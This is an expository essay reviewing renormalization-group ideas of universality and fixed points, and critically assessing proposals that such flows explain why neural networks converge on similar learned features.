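Along an eigenvector of the matrix $T$, each step multiplies the deviation from the fixed point by $b^{\,y}$, where $b$ is the width of a block and the exponent $y$ depends on the eigenvector. The deviation grows if $y$ is positive (a relevant direction) and shrinks if $y$ is negative (an irrelevant one).

The same calculation gives the exponents. Temperature is a relevant direction, so each step multiplies a small deviation $t$ from the critical temperature by $b^{\,y}$. It also divides the correlation length, counted in grid spacings, by $b$. Therefore

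$$\xi(t)=b\,\xi(b^{\,y}t).$$

Choosing $b=t^{-1/y}$ makes the right-hand side equal to $t^{-1/y}\,\xi(1)$, so $\nu=1/y$. With $\nu=0.630$, $y$ is 1.59, and doubling the block width triples the deviation in temperature.

*A Finite Size Scaling Study of Lattice Models* (Hasenbusch, 2010) gives a correction exponent for the irrelevant directions. It implies that the slowest-shrinking deviation falls to a little under 60% of its previous size with each doubling of the length scale. After ten doublings, that deviation is down to about 0.4% of its original size, while the deviation in temperature has grown about 60,000-fold. Two materials can therefore differ in many ways and still have the same exponents, but only if their temperatures are tuned very close to critical.

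### A worked example: adding random variables

The central limit theorem, which explains why sums of many independent random variables tend towards a bell curve, is a simple case of the same method. Jona-Lasinio, in *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory*, derives it as a renormalization transformation. Take two independent copies of a random variable, add them, and divide by the square root of 2:

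$$X'=\frac{X_1+X_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

Adding the two copies is the coarse-graining, because one number replaces two, and dividing by $\sqrt2$ is the rescaling. The next step combines two independent copies of $X'$ in the same way, and after ten steps the result combines 1,024 of the original variables.

Cumulants make the effect easy to follow. The first cumulant $\kappa_1$ is the mean and the second is the variance. The third measures asymmetry, and for a variable with variance 1 the fourth is the excess kurtosis. They have two useful properties: the cumulants of independent variables add, and multiplying a variable by a constant $a$ multiplies its $n$-th cumulant by $a^n$. Adding two copies therefore doubles every cumulant, and dividing by $\sqrt2$ multiplies the $n$-th by $2^{-n/2}$. Ashworth, Liò and Caso (2025), in *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations*,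 write the combined effect as

$$\kappa_n' = 2^{\,1-n/2}\,\kappa_n.$$

| Cumulant | Factor per step | Factor after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean) | 1.41 | 32 |
| 2 (variance) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 1/32 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1/1,024 |
| 6 | 0.25 | about 1/1,000,000 |

We can check this with a coin that gives +1 or −1. Its mean is 0, its variance is 1 and its fourth cumulant is −2. After one step, the possible values are $-\sqrt2$, 0 and $\sqrt2$, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The average of the fourth power is now 2. Subtracting 3, the value for a Gaussian with variance 1, gives a fourth cumulant of −1, half the original value.

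The waiting time for a random event, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, is a very different starting variable. Its distribution is lopsided, with a long tail on one side and a fourth cumulant of 6. After ten steps, its fourth cumulant is about 0.006 and the coin's is about −0.002. Both distributions are now close to a Gaussian, whose cumulants beyond the second are all zero. A Gaussian with mean 0 is the fixed point because the step leaves it unchanged.

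In this example, the mean is the one relevant direction. The variance neither grows nor shrinks, which physicists call marginal, and all the higher cumulants are irrelevant. If the mean isn't zero, it grows without limit, so one has to subtract it before starting. Subtracting the mean is equivalent to setting a magnet to its critical temperature.

A different rescaling can lead to a different fixed point. In *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group*, Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues (2010) obtain a family of fixed points, the Lévy stable laws, by changing the number that divides the sum. One example is the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so long that its variance is infinite. The average of two independent Cauchy variables has the same distribution as each of them, so the Cauchy distribution is a fixed point when the sum is divided by 2 instead of $\sqrt2$.

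The theorem can also fail when the variables depend on one another, as spins do. Jona-Lasinio works through a model in which variables favour the same sign within pairs, between pairs, between pairs of pairs, and so on. A constant $c$ between 1 and 2 sets how strongly the larger blocks interact. Under the usual rescaling, the sums still approach a Gaussian at high temperature, but their variance grows without limit at the critical temperature. *Law without law or "just" limit theorems?* (2018) explains this growth as a sign that the variables are correlated at every scale.

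Dividing by a larger number restores a Gaussian fixed point, but each step now multiplies a deviation of order $2k$ by $2/c^k$. For the fourth-order deviation, this factor is 0.89 if $c$ is 1.5 and 1.18 if $c$ is 1.3, so the deviation is irrelevant in the first model and relevant in the second. When $c$ is slightly below $\sqrt2$, there is also a non-Gaussian fixed point, which the system can reach at its critical temperature.

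Whether a detail disappears thus depends on the coarse-graining and on how the parts interact. This matters for feature convergence because Lufkin, Saxe and Grant found that the excess kurtosis of a single pixel largely determines whether a neuron learns a localized receptive field. Adding together independent copies of the pixel would erase that excess kurtosis. To explain localized filters, a flow has to preserve it or another property with the same effect.

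### A checklist for a fixed-point explanation

The two examples have the same five ingredients:

| Requirement | Sums of independent variables | Fluids and magnets |
|---|---|---|
| A space of possible systems | Distributions with finite variance | Hamiltonians |
| A coarse-graining map on that space | Add two copies and divide by √2 | Merge blocks of spins and rescale |
| A fixed point | The Gaussian | A Hamiltonian that looks the same at every scale |
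| Few relevant directions | The mean | Temperature, and magnetic field or pressure |
| Shared quantities predicted in advance | 68% of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean | $\beta\approx0.326$, $\nu\approx0.630$ |

Fixed points are common, so finding one is not enough to show renormalization-group universality. Gradient descent has a fixed point at every minimum of its loss function, but a training step adjusts weights without merging them or changing the scale. Oja's learning rule has one at the first principal component of the input, but it moves whenever that component changes.

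The number of relevant directions determines how much the theory explains. Franklin gives a rule that physicists use to sort the possible terms in a Hamiltonian beforehand. Let $\phi$ be the local average of the spins, or the corresponding density in a fluid. In $d$ dimensions, a term containing $\phi^p$ is relevant if

$$p-\frac{d(p-2)}{2}>0$$

and irrelevant if this number is negative. In three dimensions, the result is 1 for $\phi^4$ and −1 for $\phi^8$, so a difference between two materials that enters only through $\phi^8$ will not affect their exponents. For $\phi^6$ it is exactly zero, and a further calculation is needed to show that the term is irrelevant. In four dimensions, even $\phi^4$ is on the borderline.

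Only an infinite system has an infinite correlation length, so only an infinite system can flow all the way to a critical fixed point. Batterman thinks this idealization is necessary for locating the fixed point, but that the flow near it then explains the behaviour of large finite systems. Wu, in *Explaining universality*, argues that the explanation needn't involve infinite systems, because a property related to linearization explains universality. If Wu is right, the finite size of networks and brains is no objection in principle to a fixed-point explanation.

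### Do irrelevant details or common features explain universality?

Philosophers disagree about which part of this theory explains universality. Batterman and Rice (2014) ask in *Minimal Model Explanations* how a crude model can explain the behaviour of a real system it barely resembles. Their main example is a lattice gas, in which particles move on a hexagonal grid according to simple rules. The particles' average motion reproduces the flow of a real fluid through a pipe, which is fastest in the middle and slowest near the walls.

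Batterman and Rice argue that a model explains a real fluid's behavior because we can show that the details in which the two differ are irrelevant to that behavior, not because they have certain features in common. We can show this with the renormalization group, which takes both systems to the same fixed point. The same analysis identifies the features that all members of the universality class must share, which for fluid flow are locality, conservation and symmetry.

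Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, raises three objections:

1. Membership of a universality class is symmetrical. If it lets the lattice gas explain water, it should also let water explain the lattice gas, but scientists don't explain simple models by the behaviour of messy real systems.
2. Flowing to the same fixed point is itself something the systems have in common, so the account turns into the kind of explanation that Batterman and Rice reject.
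3. An explanation that appeals to a common feature doesn't also have to explain why the feature is common. A symmetry can explain how a fluid behaves even if we don't know why the fluid has that symmetry.

McKenna, in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, replies that Batterman and Rice want to explain a pattern across many systems rather than the behaviour of one fluid. On this reading, neither the lattice gas nor water explains the other, which answers the objection about symmetry. McKenna also thinks we can't rely on the lattice gas to explain a particular fluid until we know why the pattern is robust, because the resemblance might otherwise be a coincidence.

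Alexander Reutlinger's position is close to Lange's. He thinks renormalization explanations work in an ordinary way, by identifying the dimension and symmetry that fluids and magnets share. Batterman replies that this doesn't explain why dimension and symmetry matter when so much else does not. He cites the physicist Michael Fisher, who imagined a computer powerful enough to solve the quantum equations for a material. Even if it produced the right exponent, we still wouldn't understand why the exponent depends on so little.

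Lange seems right that common features are essential. Hasenbusch characterizes a universality class by the dimension of the system, the range of its interactions and the symmetry of its order parameter, the quantity that becomes non-zero on one side of the transition. A thin magnetic film and a thick block of the same material can be in different classes because their dimensions differ. The fixed-point explanation therefore relies on shared constraints too. But Batterman is right that a list of shared features is an incomplete explanation without a reason to think the list is sufficient. The renormalization-group flow supplies that reason and gives the values of the exponents.

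Franklin adds that the convergence of trajectories in an abstract space doesn't explain anything about real systems unless we can connect the trajectories to those systems. He argues that block-spin calculations fail this test, because physicists usually carry them out for one representative model in each class and do not model the various fluids and magnets separately. He prefers the field-theoretic method, which starts from a general Hamiltonian for $\phi$ and shows that extra terms are irrelevant. Batterman objects that this Hamiltonian already leaves out the microscopic details and has the symmetry built in, so starting from it assumes some of what should be explained. Franklin accepts that nobody can, in practice, write down the irrelevant terms for each real material.

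Methods other than the renormalization group can also show that a detail is irrelevant. Franklin notes that an explanation of universality could use different mathematics, and the symmetry theorem of Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues is already an example for networks.

Morita (2026) notes in *Universality as Presupposed and Recovered Simplicity* that the ideal gas law is universal in a broad sense, because many chemically different gases approximately obey it. Yet its derivation needs no renormalization. It assumes that molecules have negligible volume and don't interact, which removes most of the differences between gases from the start. In critical phenomena, by contrast, the particles interact strongly and their simple shared behavior has to be derived.

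The first layer of a convolutional network may be more like the ideal gas. The theory of Poggio, Mutch and colleagues suggests that the layer's built-in local windows and pair correlations are enough to produce Gabor-like filters. If so, a renormalization-group flow would have little heterogeneity left to remove.

### What is a microscopic detail in a network?

For a magnet, the microscopic details include the kind of atom and the strengths of the forces between neighbours. In a thought experiment, Kadanoff varied such details continuously, for example by changing nickel into iron or adding interactions between second-nearest neighbours. The exponents stay the same under these changes, but they change if the spins become free to point in any direction, because that changes the symmetry. It is less obvious which properties of a network should count as microscopic details and which should play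 the role of symmetry.

The random seed is the usual candidate for an irrelevant detail, but two runs with different seeds are more like two samples of iron than like iron and nickel. The two samples have different arrangements of spins at any given moment, and explaining why they have the same critical temperature doesn't require the renormalization group. Morita discusses the distinction between robustness, which is insensitivity to microscopic variation within one type of system, and universality, which is insensitivity to differences between types. Agreement between seeds is therefore evidence of robustness, while evidence of universality would be agreement between different types of system, such as a convolutional network and a visual cortex.

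Width, the number of units in a layer, resembles the number of atoms in a sample. Adding atoms to a large sample hardly changes its properties, and the same may be true of adding units to a wide layer. But the bottleneck in Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues' networks changed the type of filter they learned. So a fixed-point theory could treat width as irrelevant only above some minimum, which it would have to predict.

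Different parts of a network's architecture probably belong in different categories. Convolution applies the same filter everywhere, which is a symmetry, and small filters limit the range over which pixels interact at the first layer. In physics, symmetry and interaction range help define the universality class. The exact shape of the nonlinearity or the number of later layers might be irrelevant in the technical sense, but showing this requires a calculation.

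Data is the hardest case because its role depends on what we take the system to be. If the system is the network, the images are an outside influence, like an applied field. If the system is the collection of images, the pixels correspond to spins, and correlations between them determine what survives coarse-graining. In that case universality comes from the images, and the network only detects it. Anyone defending the fixed-point explanation has to choose between these definitions before deciding whether changing the dataset should change the features.

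The choice of scale is also open. In a magnet, scale means distance, and it is clear which spins are neighbours. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want to apply renormalization to neural networks, but they say in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* that neither scale nor closeness has an equally obvious meaning there. Two parts of a network might be close because they respond to neighbouring pixels, or because they represent similar things. They regard width, learning rate, dataset size and the variance of the starting weights as control parameters, which may select a network's regime but do not provide a direction for coarse-graining. They suspect that any natural scale will combine several quantities researchers can already measure, such as the noise level in an image generator or the variance along different directions of a representation.

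## Has any fixed-point flow been shown to determine the features networks learn?

No one has yet derived a trained network's filters from a renormalization-group flow. Researchers have proposed several flows for networks, and some of the proposals include theorems. The proposals differ mainly in what they treat as scale, which can be layer depth, the order in which a network can learn patterns, or training time. They also differ in what reaches the fixed point, which is often something other than a feature, such as the rate at which errors fall as the training set grows.

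### Block spins and Boltzmann machines

The best-known proposal treats depth as scale. Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, compared Kadanoff's block spins with restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs), which are networks that learn the probability distribution of their input instead of labels. An RBM has a layer of visible units $v_i$, such as black and white pixels, and a layer of hidden units $h_j$. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, and units in the same layer don't connect. Each joint configuration has an energy

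$$E(v,h)=\sum_j b_jh_j+\sum_{i,j}v_iw_{ij}h_j+\sum_i c_iv_i$$

and a probability proportional to $e^{-E}$. Training adjusts the weights $w_{ij}$ and the biases $b_j$ and $c_i$ until the visible units reproduce the distribution of the data as closely as possible. To build a deep network, one uses the activity of the hidden units as data for a second RBM, and so on.

Kadanoff's variational method also introduces hidden spins. It couples them to the original spins through a function $T(v,h)$ and obtains the new Hamiltonian $H'$ by summing over the original spins:

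$$e^{-H'(h)}=\sum_v e^{T(v,h)-H(v)}.$$

One then adjusts $T$ to keep the free energy, $-\log\sum_v e^{-H(v)}$, as close as possible to its old value. The free energy stays exactly the same if $\sum_h e^{T(v,h)}=1$ for every $v$.

Mehta and Schwab connect the two methods by setting $T=-E+H$, where $H$ is the Hamiltonian of the data. Then $H$ cancels, leaving $e^{-H'(h)}=\sum_v e^{-E(v,h)}$. The right-hand side is, up to a constant factor, the probability that the RBM assigns to the hidden configuration $h$, so both methods describe the hidden spins with the same Hamiltonian. The coarse-graining is exact if the RBM reproduces the data perfectly.

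The algebra is correct, but it hardly restricts what the hidden units represent. The two Hamiltonians agree for any weights, including random ones. Even an exact step can discard everything of interest. Suppose we set each hidden spin by flipping a coin, ignoring the visible spins. The probabilities of the hidden configurations still sum to 1, so taking $T$ to be their logarithm leaves the free energy unchanged. In block-spin renormalization, the hidden spins are informative because a physicist chooses each one to summarize a group of neighbours. The mapping doesn't specify what a network's hidden units should summarize, and it has no counterpart to rescaling.

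Mehta and Schwab also worked through the one-dimensional Ising model. Summing over every other spin turns a chain with coupling $J$ into one with coupling $J'$, where

$$\tanh J'=\tanh^2J.$$

If the coupling starts at $J=1$, its next four values are 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. A deep network can carry out these steps if each layer contains the spins that survive from the layer below. Its weights come from the renormalization calculation rather than from training. The flow ends at $J=0$, where all the spins are independent, so a network that reached this fixed point would have no structure left to represent.

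In a stack of RBMs trained on spin patterns sampled from the two-dimensional Ising model, units in the higher layers came to depend on compact blocks of spins. No other proposal comes as close to a result about receptive fields. However, spins in this model are most strongly correlated with their neighbours, so the shared-constraints explanation also predicts compact blocks.

Lin and Tegmark argued that the mapping was invalid, and Schwab and Mehta replied that they had misunderstood Kadanoff's procedure. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick raised a more lasting objection in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016). They regarded renormalization as a kind of supervised learning, because we can judge the accuracy of a coarse-graining scheme only after specifying which macroscopic quantities it should preserve. For a magnet, these are large-scale properties, but the features wanted in most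 machine learning are not. One could replace the change of scale with another transformation, but they thought it remained to be seen whether intuition about fixed points would give concrete insight into learning algorithms.

### Comparing learned flows with the Ising model

The Ising model allows a direct test because physicists know how it behaves under renormalization. Temperature is a relevant direction, so coarse-graining makes a system slightly above the critical temperature look hotter and one slightly below it look colder.

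Iso, Shiba and Yokoo (2018), in *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow*, trained an RBM on two-dimensional spin patterns with temperatures from 0 to 6, in units where the critical temperature is 2.27. They then repeatedly passed patterns from the visible layer to the hidden layer and back, and estimated the temperature of the results. The temperature moved towards the critical value, making it an attracting point of the learned flow, whereas it is an unstable fixed point of renormalization. Each pass back and forth also restores the original number of spins, so repeating it isn't a sequence of coarse-graining steps.

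*Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng, 2019) makes a narrower comparison between one layer of an RBM trained on Ising data and one renormalization step. Some patterns in the correlations between hidden and visible units resembled those from renormalization, but there were also important differences. Even close agreement on a single step would not show where repeated steps lead.

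These tests are strict for an analogy but lenient for an explanation of vision, because Ising data come from a system with a known fixed point. For photographs, one would first have to show that a suitable fixed point exists.

### The flow through an untrained network

Roberts, Yaida and Hanin (2022), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, derived a different flow with depth, which they call representation group flow. It describes how the kernel, a table of how similarly a layer responds to each pair of inputs, changes from layer to layer. In a very wide network with random weights, the kernel of one layer determines the kernel of the next.

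We can follow this calculation for the common nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero (ReLU). If the biases are zero and the variance of the weights keeps the overall size of the signal constant, the angle $\theta$ between the representations of two inputs changes from one layer to the next according to

$$\cos\theta'=\frac{\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

Two inputs that start 90 degrees apart are 71 degrees apart after one layer, 60 after two and 53 after three. The angle keeps shrinking, roughly in inverse proportion to depth, and at the fixed point all inputs point in the same direction.

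Roberts, Yaida and Hanin sort nonlinearities into universality classes by the behaviour of this flow. ReLU belongs to a class in which the size of the signal can stay constant at any value. With tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, the squared size of the signal decays in inverse proportion to depth even with the best choice of weights. The classification helps in choosing starting weights, because a network trains badly if its signals vanish or explode.

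But these classes describe networks before training. In the limit of infinite width, with the scaling the book uses, training doesn't change the hidden features. The book also calculates how features change in networks of finite width, where the amount of change depends on the ratio of depth to width. The layer-to-layer flow starts at the first layer, so nothing in it makes first-layer weights converge on edge detectors.

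### Broader data and a data-independent distribution

A more ambitious proposal is that deep networks approach a representation that doesn't depend on their data. In *Absolute abstraction*, Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues (2024) argue that depth alone can't produce such a representation, because depth corresponds only to coarse-graining. They identify the missing rescaling step with breadth, the variety of the training data.

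They define a representation as a probability distribution over $n$ hidden units, each of which is on (1) or off (0). The units are in order, from the broadest feature to the most detailed. One step of their transformation widens the range of data while keeping the number of units fixed:

1. Add a new broadest feature that is on half the time, independently of the others.
2. With probability $\alpha$, replace the whole pattern with the featureless one, in which every unit is off. The value of $\alpha$ keeps the entropy of the representation constant.
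3. Drop the most detailed feature, so that $n$ remain.

Orientale Caputo and colleagues prove that this transformation has a unique fixed point, which is closely related to a distribution called the Hierarchical Feature Model:

$$h(s)\propto e^{-g\,m_s},$$

where $m_s$ is the position of the most detailed unit that is on in pattern $s$, and $g$ sets the cost of detail. For example, with three units and $g=\log 3$, the pattern 000 has a probability of 59%, 100 has 20%, and 010 and 110 have 6.5% each. The remaining four patterns, all of which use the third unit, have about 2% each.

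The theorem is sound, but the proposed step almost guarantees its conclusion. Every step inserts a coin flip and deletes an old feature, so if $\alpha$ is constant, nothing about the original features remains after $n$ steps. The assumption that real networks change this way when their training data become more varied needs evidence, because new data might well be related to features a network already has.

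Their experiments give partial support. They trained ten-layer stacks of RBMs on increasingly varied collections of small images, beginning with handwritten digits and adding letters, pictures of clothing and, in some runs, photographs of objects. The hidden distribution generally moved closer to the model when both depth and the breadth of the data increased. At a fixed depth, however, it first approached the model as they added data, then moved away. In one series, adding the photographs made the representation collapse.

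The results were cleaner for autoencoders, which compress an image into a few units and then reconstruct it. With 12 units in the compressed layer, the match improved with the depth of the network and the breadth of its training data. In the deepest network trained on the most varied data, the ten most common patterns were also the ten most probable under the fixed-point distribution. But because the units in a trained network have no natural order, Orientale Caputo and colleagues searched for the best-matching order among the 479 million possible ones. They also chose which value of each unit to count as "off". These choices make agreement easier to get, though they wouldn't produce it from every distribution.

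Even a perfect match would not determine which features a network learns. Orientale Caputo and colleagues deliberately ignore what each unit represents. On their account, all information about the particular data ends up in the connections that turn hidden patterns back into images, so a network trained on photographs and one trained on speech could have the same distribution of hidden patterns without sharing any features.

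### A flow that predicts learning curves

The most complete renormalization calculation for networks concerns learning curves, which show how error falls with the amount of training data. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, note that data and models have no generally accepted notion of scale. They therefore use the order in which a network can learn different patterns as the scale.

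They start from a very wide network, whose possible outputs before it sees any data follow a Gaussian distribution described by a kernel. The eigenfunctions of the kernel, or modes, are patterns of output across the whole range of inputs. Mode $k$ has variance $\lambda_k$, which they assume falls as $k^{-1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is now an exponent that depends on the data and the architecture. After training on $P$ examples, the network learns a fraction

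$$\frac{\lambda_k}{\lambda_k+\kappa/P}$$

of the target's component along mode $k$, where $\kappa$ is the noise level in training. It learns high-variance modes almost completely and low-variance modes hardly at all. The boundary lies at $k_P=(P/\kappa)^{1/(1+\alpha)}$. If $\alpha=0.2$, ten times as much data moves the boundary out by a factor of 6.8.

The renormalization step removes the modes with the lowest variance, works out their average effect on the others, and relabels the remaining modes to cover the original range. It therefore includes both the coarse-graining and the rescaling that a renormalization flow needs. The flow changes a small set of parameters that describe the distribution of the network's outputs. One of them, $U$, measures a departure from Gaussian behaviour, which could come from finite width or a change in the loss function.

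$U$ grows as the calculation removes modes, so it is a relevant direction. But the calculation stops at $k_P$, because the network can learn the modes below that boundary. More data leaves fewer modes to remove, so $U$ grows less. Two networks with different values of $U$ therefore behave more alike as their training sets grow, and both approach the Gaussian process, the fixed point at $U=0$.

Peraza Coppola and colleagues assume that the squared components of the target fall as $k^{-1-\beta}$. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=0.3$, the error in the network's average prediction falls as $P^{-0.25}$ at the fixed point, while the corrections due to $U$ fall faster, as $P^{-0.42}$ and $P^{-0.5}$. In simulations of the model, their calculation predicted errors better than either the Gaussian theory or a simple first-order correction. It also predicted how to change the noise level and $U$ so that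 training on 500 examples would match training on 1,000 for the modes they share.

The derivation isn't a rigorous proof. It assumes power laws for the kernel and the target, treats $U$ as small and drops some of the terms that the flow generates. In physics, each term in a renormalization flow normally has a single exponent for its growth, but here different effects of $U$ grow at different rates, so $U$ has a range of exponents.

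The result doesn't explain why networks learn similar features. The calculation takes the kernel and the distribution of inputs as given, and these determine the modes, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. At the fixed point, networks behave like infinitely wide ones whose hidden features don't change during training. The universality is in the shape of a learning curve, which networks with quite different filters could share.

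### Training time as scale

Two papers from 2026 look for a fixed point in training itself. Gong and Xia (2026), in *Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family*, claim that training a fully connected network is equivalent to renormalizing its data. They consider inputs with a probability density proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\sum_{r=1}^{R}\theta_r\,(x^{T}Ax)^r\right),$$

where $A$ is a positive-definite matrix and each $\theta_r$ is positive. They write a formula of the same form for the outputs of the last hidden layer, with parameters $\tilde\theta_r$ that change during training. Their theorem states that these parameters converge to $\theta_r^*$, the fixed-point values of the data's parameters.

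Most of the important steps in Gong and Xia's proof are assumptions. They assume that the fixed point exists and that training leaves certain correlation functions unchanged, which they justify by analogy with physics. The proof also uses a freely chosen function of time that has the fixed-point values $\theta_r^*$ built into it. They assign the parameters $\tilde\theta_r$ to the network to satisfy these conditions, rather than measuring them in a trained network.

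Their fixed point isn't universal in the physical sense either. After a change of coordinates, the renormalization step only rescales the data, which multiplies $\theta_r$ by $c^r$ for some number $c$. With two parameters, the ratio $\theta_2/\theta_1^2$ stays constant because its numerator and denominator are both multiplied by $c^2$. Two distributions of different shapes therefore stay different unless all their parameters go to zero or infinity, so no detail about the shape of the data is irrelevant.

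The choice of data also rules out the features of interest. The density depends on $x$ only through $x^TAx$, so it is constant on ellipsoids. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant showed that such data can give the neuron they studied only sinusoidal weights, never a localized receptive field. Gong and Xia add that their conclusion doesn't depend on the network's structure. Their theorem is therefore very general, but it can't explain why a bottleneck or a convolution changes what a network learns.

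In *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, Martin (2026) studies the weights directly. For a layer with an $N\times M$ weight matrix $W$, he examines the eigenvalues of $W^TW/N$, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies different directions of its input. In many well-trained layers, the density of large eigenvalues falls off as a power law, $\rho(\lambda)\propto\lambda^{-\alpha}$, and the best layers often have an exponent $\alpha$ near 2. This pattern was observed in thousands of layers from hundreds of trained models.

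Martin proposes that $\alpha=2$ marks a fixed point. The total contribution of the eigenvalues between $\lambda$ and $2\lambda$ is

$$\int_\lambda^{2\lambda}\lambda'\,\rho(\lambda')\,d\lambda'\;\propto\;\int_\lambda^{2\lambda}(\lambda')^{1-\alpha}\,d\lambda'.$$

When $\alpha=2$, this integral is $\log 2$ for every $\lambda$, so each doubling of the eigenvalue contributes equally. When $\alpha=3$, the contribution halves with each doubling, so small eigenvalues dominate. When $\alpha=1.5$, the contribution grows by about 41% with each doubling, so a few large eigenvalues dominate, which he associates with overfitting.

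He states how well supported each part is. A separate condition, that the product of the retained eigenvalues equals 1, comes from an earlier theory that relies on approximations. The value $\alpha\approx2$ is an empirical finding, which he supports with arguments about scale and statistical fluctuations. The renormalization map is a working definition. So far, no flow has been shown to require the observed regularity.

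A spectrum also contains less information about features than any of the measures used to compare first layers. Multiplying $W$ by a rotation on one side mixes the filters with one another, and on the other side it mixes the pixels. Neither rotation changes the eigenvalues, so we could turn every Gabor filter in a layer into noise without changing $\alpha$.

The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | What flows | Scale | Fixed point | What it describes |
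|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehta and Schwab | Hamiltonian of the units | Depth | Independent spins, for the Ising chain | Hidden spins in RBMs |
| Roberts, Yaida and Hanin | Similarity between inputs | Depth | All inputs aligned, for ReLU | Networks before training |
| Orientale Caputo and colleagues | Distribution of hidden patterns | Depth and breadth of data | A distribution related to the Hierarchical Feature Model | How often patterns occur |
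| Peraza Coppola and colleagues | Parameters of the output distribution | Kernel modes | Gaussian process | Learning curves |
| Gong and Xia | Parameters assigned to hidden outputs | Training time | Rescaled parameters of the data | Those parameters |
| Martin | Eigenvalues of a layer's weights | Size of eigenvalue, during training | Exponent near 2 | Weight spectra |

Several of these fixed points are too simple to contain a visual feature. Independent spins have no edges, and a layer that represents all images the same way can't detect edges. The critical point of a magnet is a fixed point with rich structure, but none of these proposals includes a counterpart for a network trained on photographs.

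### Convergence without renormalization

Training can also, without coarse-graining, remove differences between networks. In *When Representations Align*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2024) derived a theory that barely depends on architecture. They split a network into an encoder, which maps an input to a hidden representation, and a decoder, which maps the representation to an output. They assumed the network is flexible enough for both maps to behave like arbitrary smooth functions.

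They then consider two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose hidden representations start close together. Over such a short distance, smooth maps are nearly linear, so gradient descent only has to adjust their slopes and the average output. The architecture enters through effective learning rates, $1/\tau_h$ for the encoder and $1/\tau_y$ for the decoder, which van Rossem and Saxe fit to each network. If the initial weights are small, the final distance $d$ between the two representations satisfies

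$$d^2=\sqrt{\frac{\tau_y}{\tau_h}}\;\lVert x_2-x_1\rVert\,\lVert y_2-y_1\rVert,$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the target outputs. Inputs with the same target merge, whereas doubling the difference between the targets increases the distance by 41%. If the initial weights are large, the distance depends on the random starting values instead.

After van Rossem and Saxe fitted two constants for each network, their equations matched the training of networks with several kinds of connection and nonlinearity on two data points. The equations were less successful in other settings. With four data points, a 20-layer network merged both pairs with equal targets, as predicted, but a two-layer network merged only one pair. For handwritten digits, the predicted and actual distances had a correlation of 0.70, which fell to 0.51 without pairs of the same digit. The theory describes only the later layers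 well, and van Rossem and Saxe see no clear way to extend it to larger datasets.

Their result shows how networks can agree when they are flexible enough that their architecture doesn't matter. There is a stable fixed point, but its location depends on the inputs and targets. Networks agree on it because they share data and an objective, so the result supports the shared-constraints explanation. The result applies least to the first layer, where small filters restrict the encoder most.

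A second example concerns the random starting weights. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, studied stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights in finite steps using a small random batch of examples each time. They showed that, to a first approximation, these steps act like continuous gradient descent on a modified loss,

$$F=L+\frac{\eta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert g\rVert^2,$$

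where $L$ is the original loss, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient from one batch. The extra term favours weights for which the gradient fluctuates less.

A network with two weights shows why this matters. The network multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, so the weights (1, 6) and (2, 3) compute the same function. Continuous gradient descent never changes $w_1^2-w_2^2$, so the final weights depend on the starting ones. But among weights that compute the same function, the squared gradient is proportional to $w_1^2+w_2^2$. This sum is 37 for the first pair, 13 for the second, and at its minimum of 12 when both weights equal $\sqrt6$. The extra term therefore pushes the network towards equal weights, whatever its starting weights.

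Ziyin and colleagues proved a much stronger result for deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinearities. Without weight decay and in the limit of a small learning rate, every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of another at the global minimum of the modified loss, up to a rotation and an overall scale. This holds even if the networks have different depths and widths, or are trained on differently transformed versions of the same data. The theorem applies at the minimum, and they argue that symmetry leads stochastic gradient descent there from any starting point. In their experiments, pairs of six-layer networks trained on differently transformed digits became almost perfectly aligned, including pairs with a tanh nonlinearity.

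Weight decay, a common penalty on the size of the weights, breaks this agreement. Suppose a four-layer network has to stretch one direction by a factor of 4 and leave another unchanged. With a little weight decay and no gradient noise, each layer stretches the first direction by the same factor. The total stretch is then 1.41 at the first hidden layer and 2.83 at the third, and no rotation or overall scaling can make those representations equal. Training usually involves both noise and weight decay, so Ziyin and colleagues expect real networks to fall somewhere in between.

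They call the modified loss "renormalized", but their argument involves no coarse-graining. It relies on the fact that many sets of weights compute the same function and the training algorithm is biased toward some of them. Their theorem follows from symmetry, as does the one by Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues. The symmetry also leaves a rotation free, so their theorem doesn't determine what any single unit detects. A model in which all hidden layers are equivalent also can't explain why real networks detect edges in early layers and objects in later ones.

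### Should we expect such a fixed point?

Greenspan and colleagues want to use renormalization to simplify trained networks while preserving important behaviour. Ideally, their methods would limit how much the discarded details could affect that behaviour. This aim doesn't require different networks to share a fixed point. They don't expect a single correct way to coarse-grain a network. They think coarse-graining without a stopping point would leave only meaningless noise, so they would stop at the scale of whatever behaviour they wanted to measure.

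They are cautious about universality and see "no fundamental reason a NN theory space must have this fixed point structure", where NN stands for neural network. Even if fixed points exist, it is unclear how close to one a network must be to belong to its universality class, or whether the network would stay there under further training or a change in the training settings. Networks may also need many features even in a coarse description, whereas a fluid near its critical point has only a few relevant directions.

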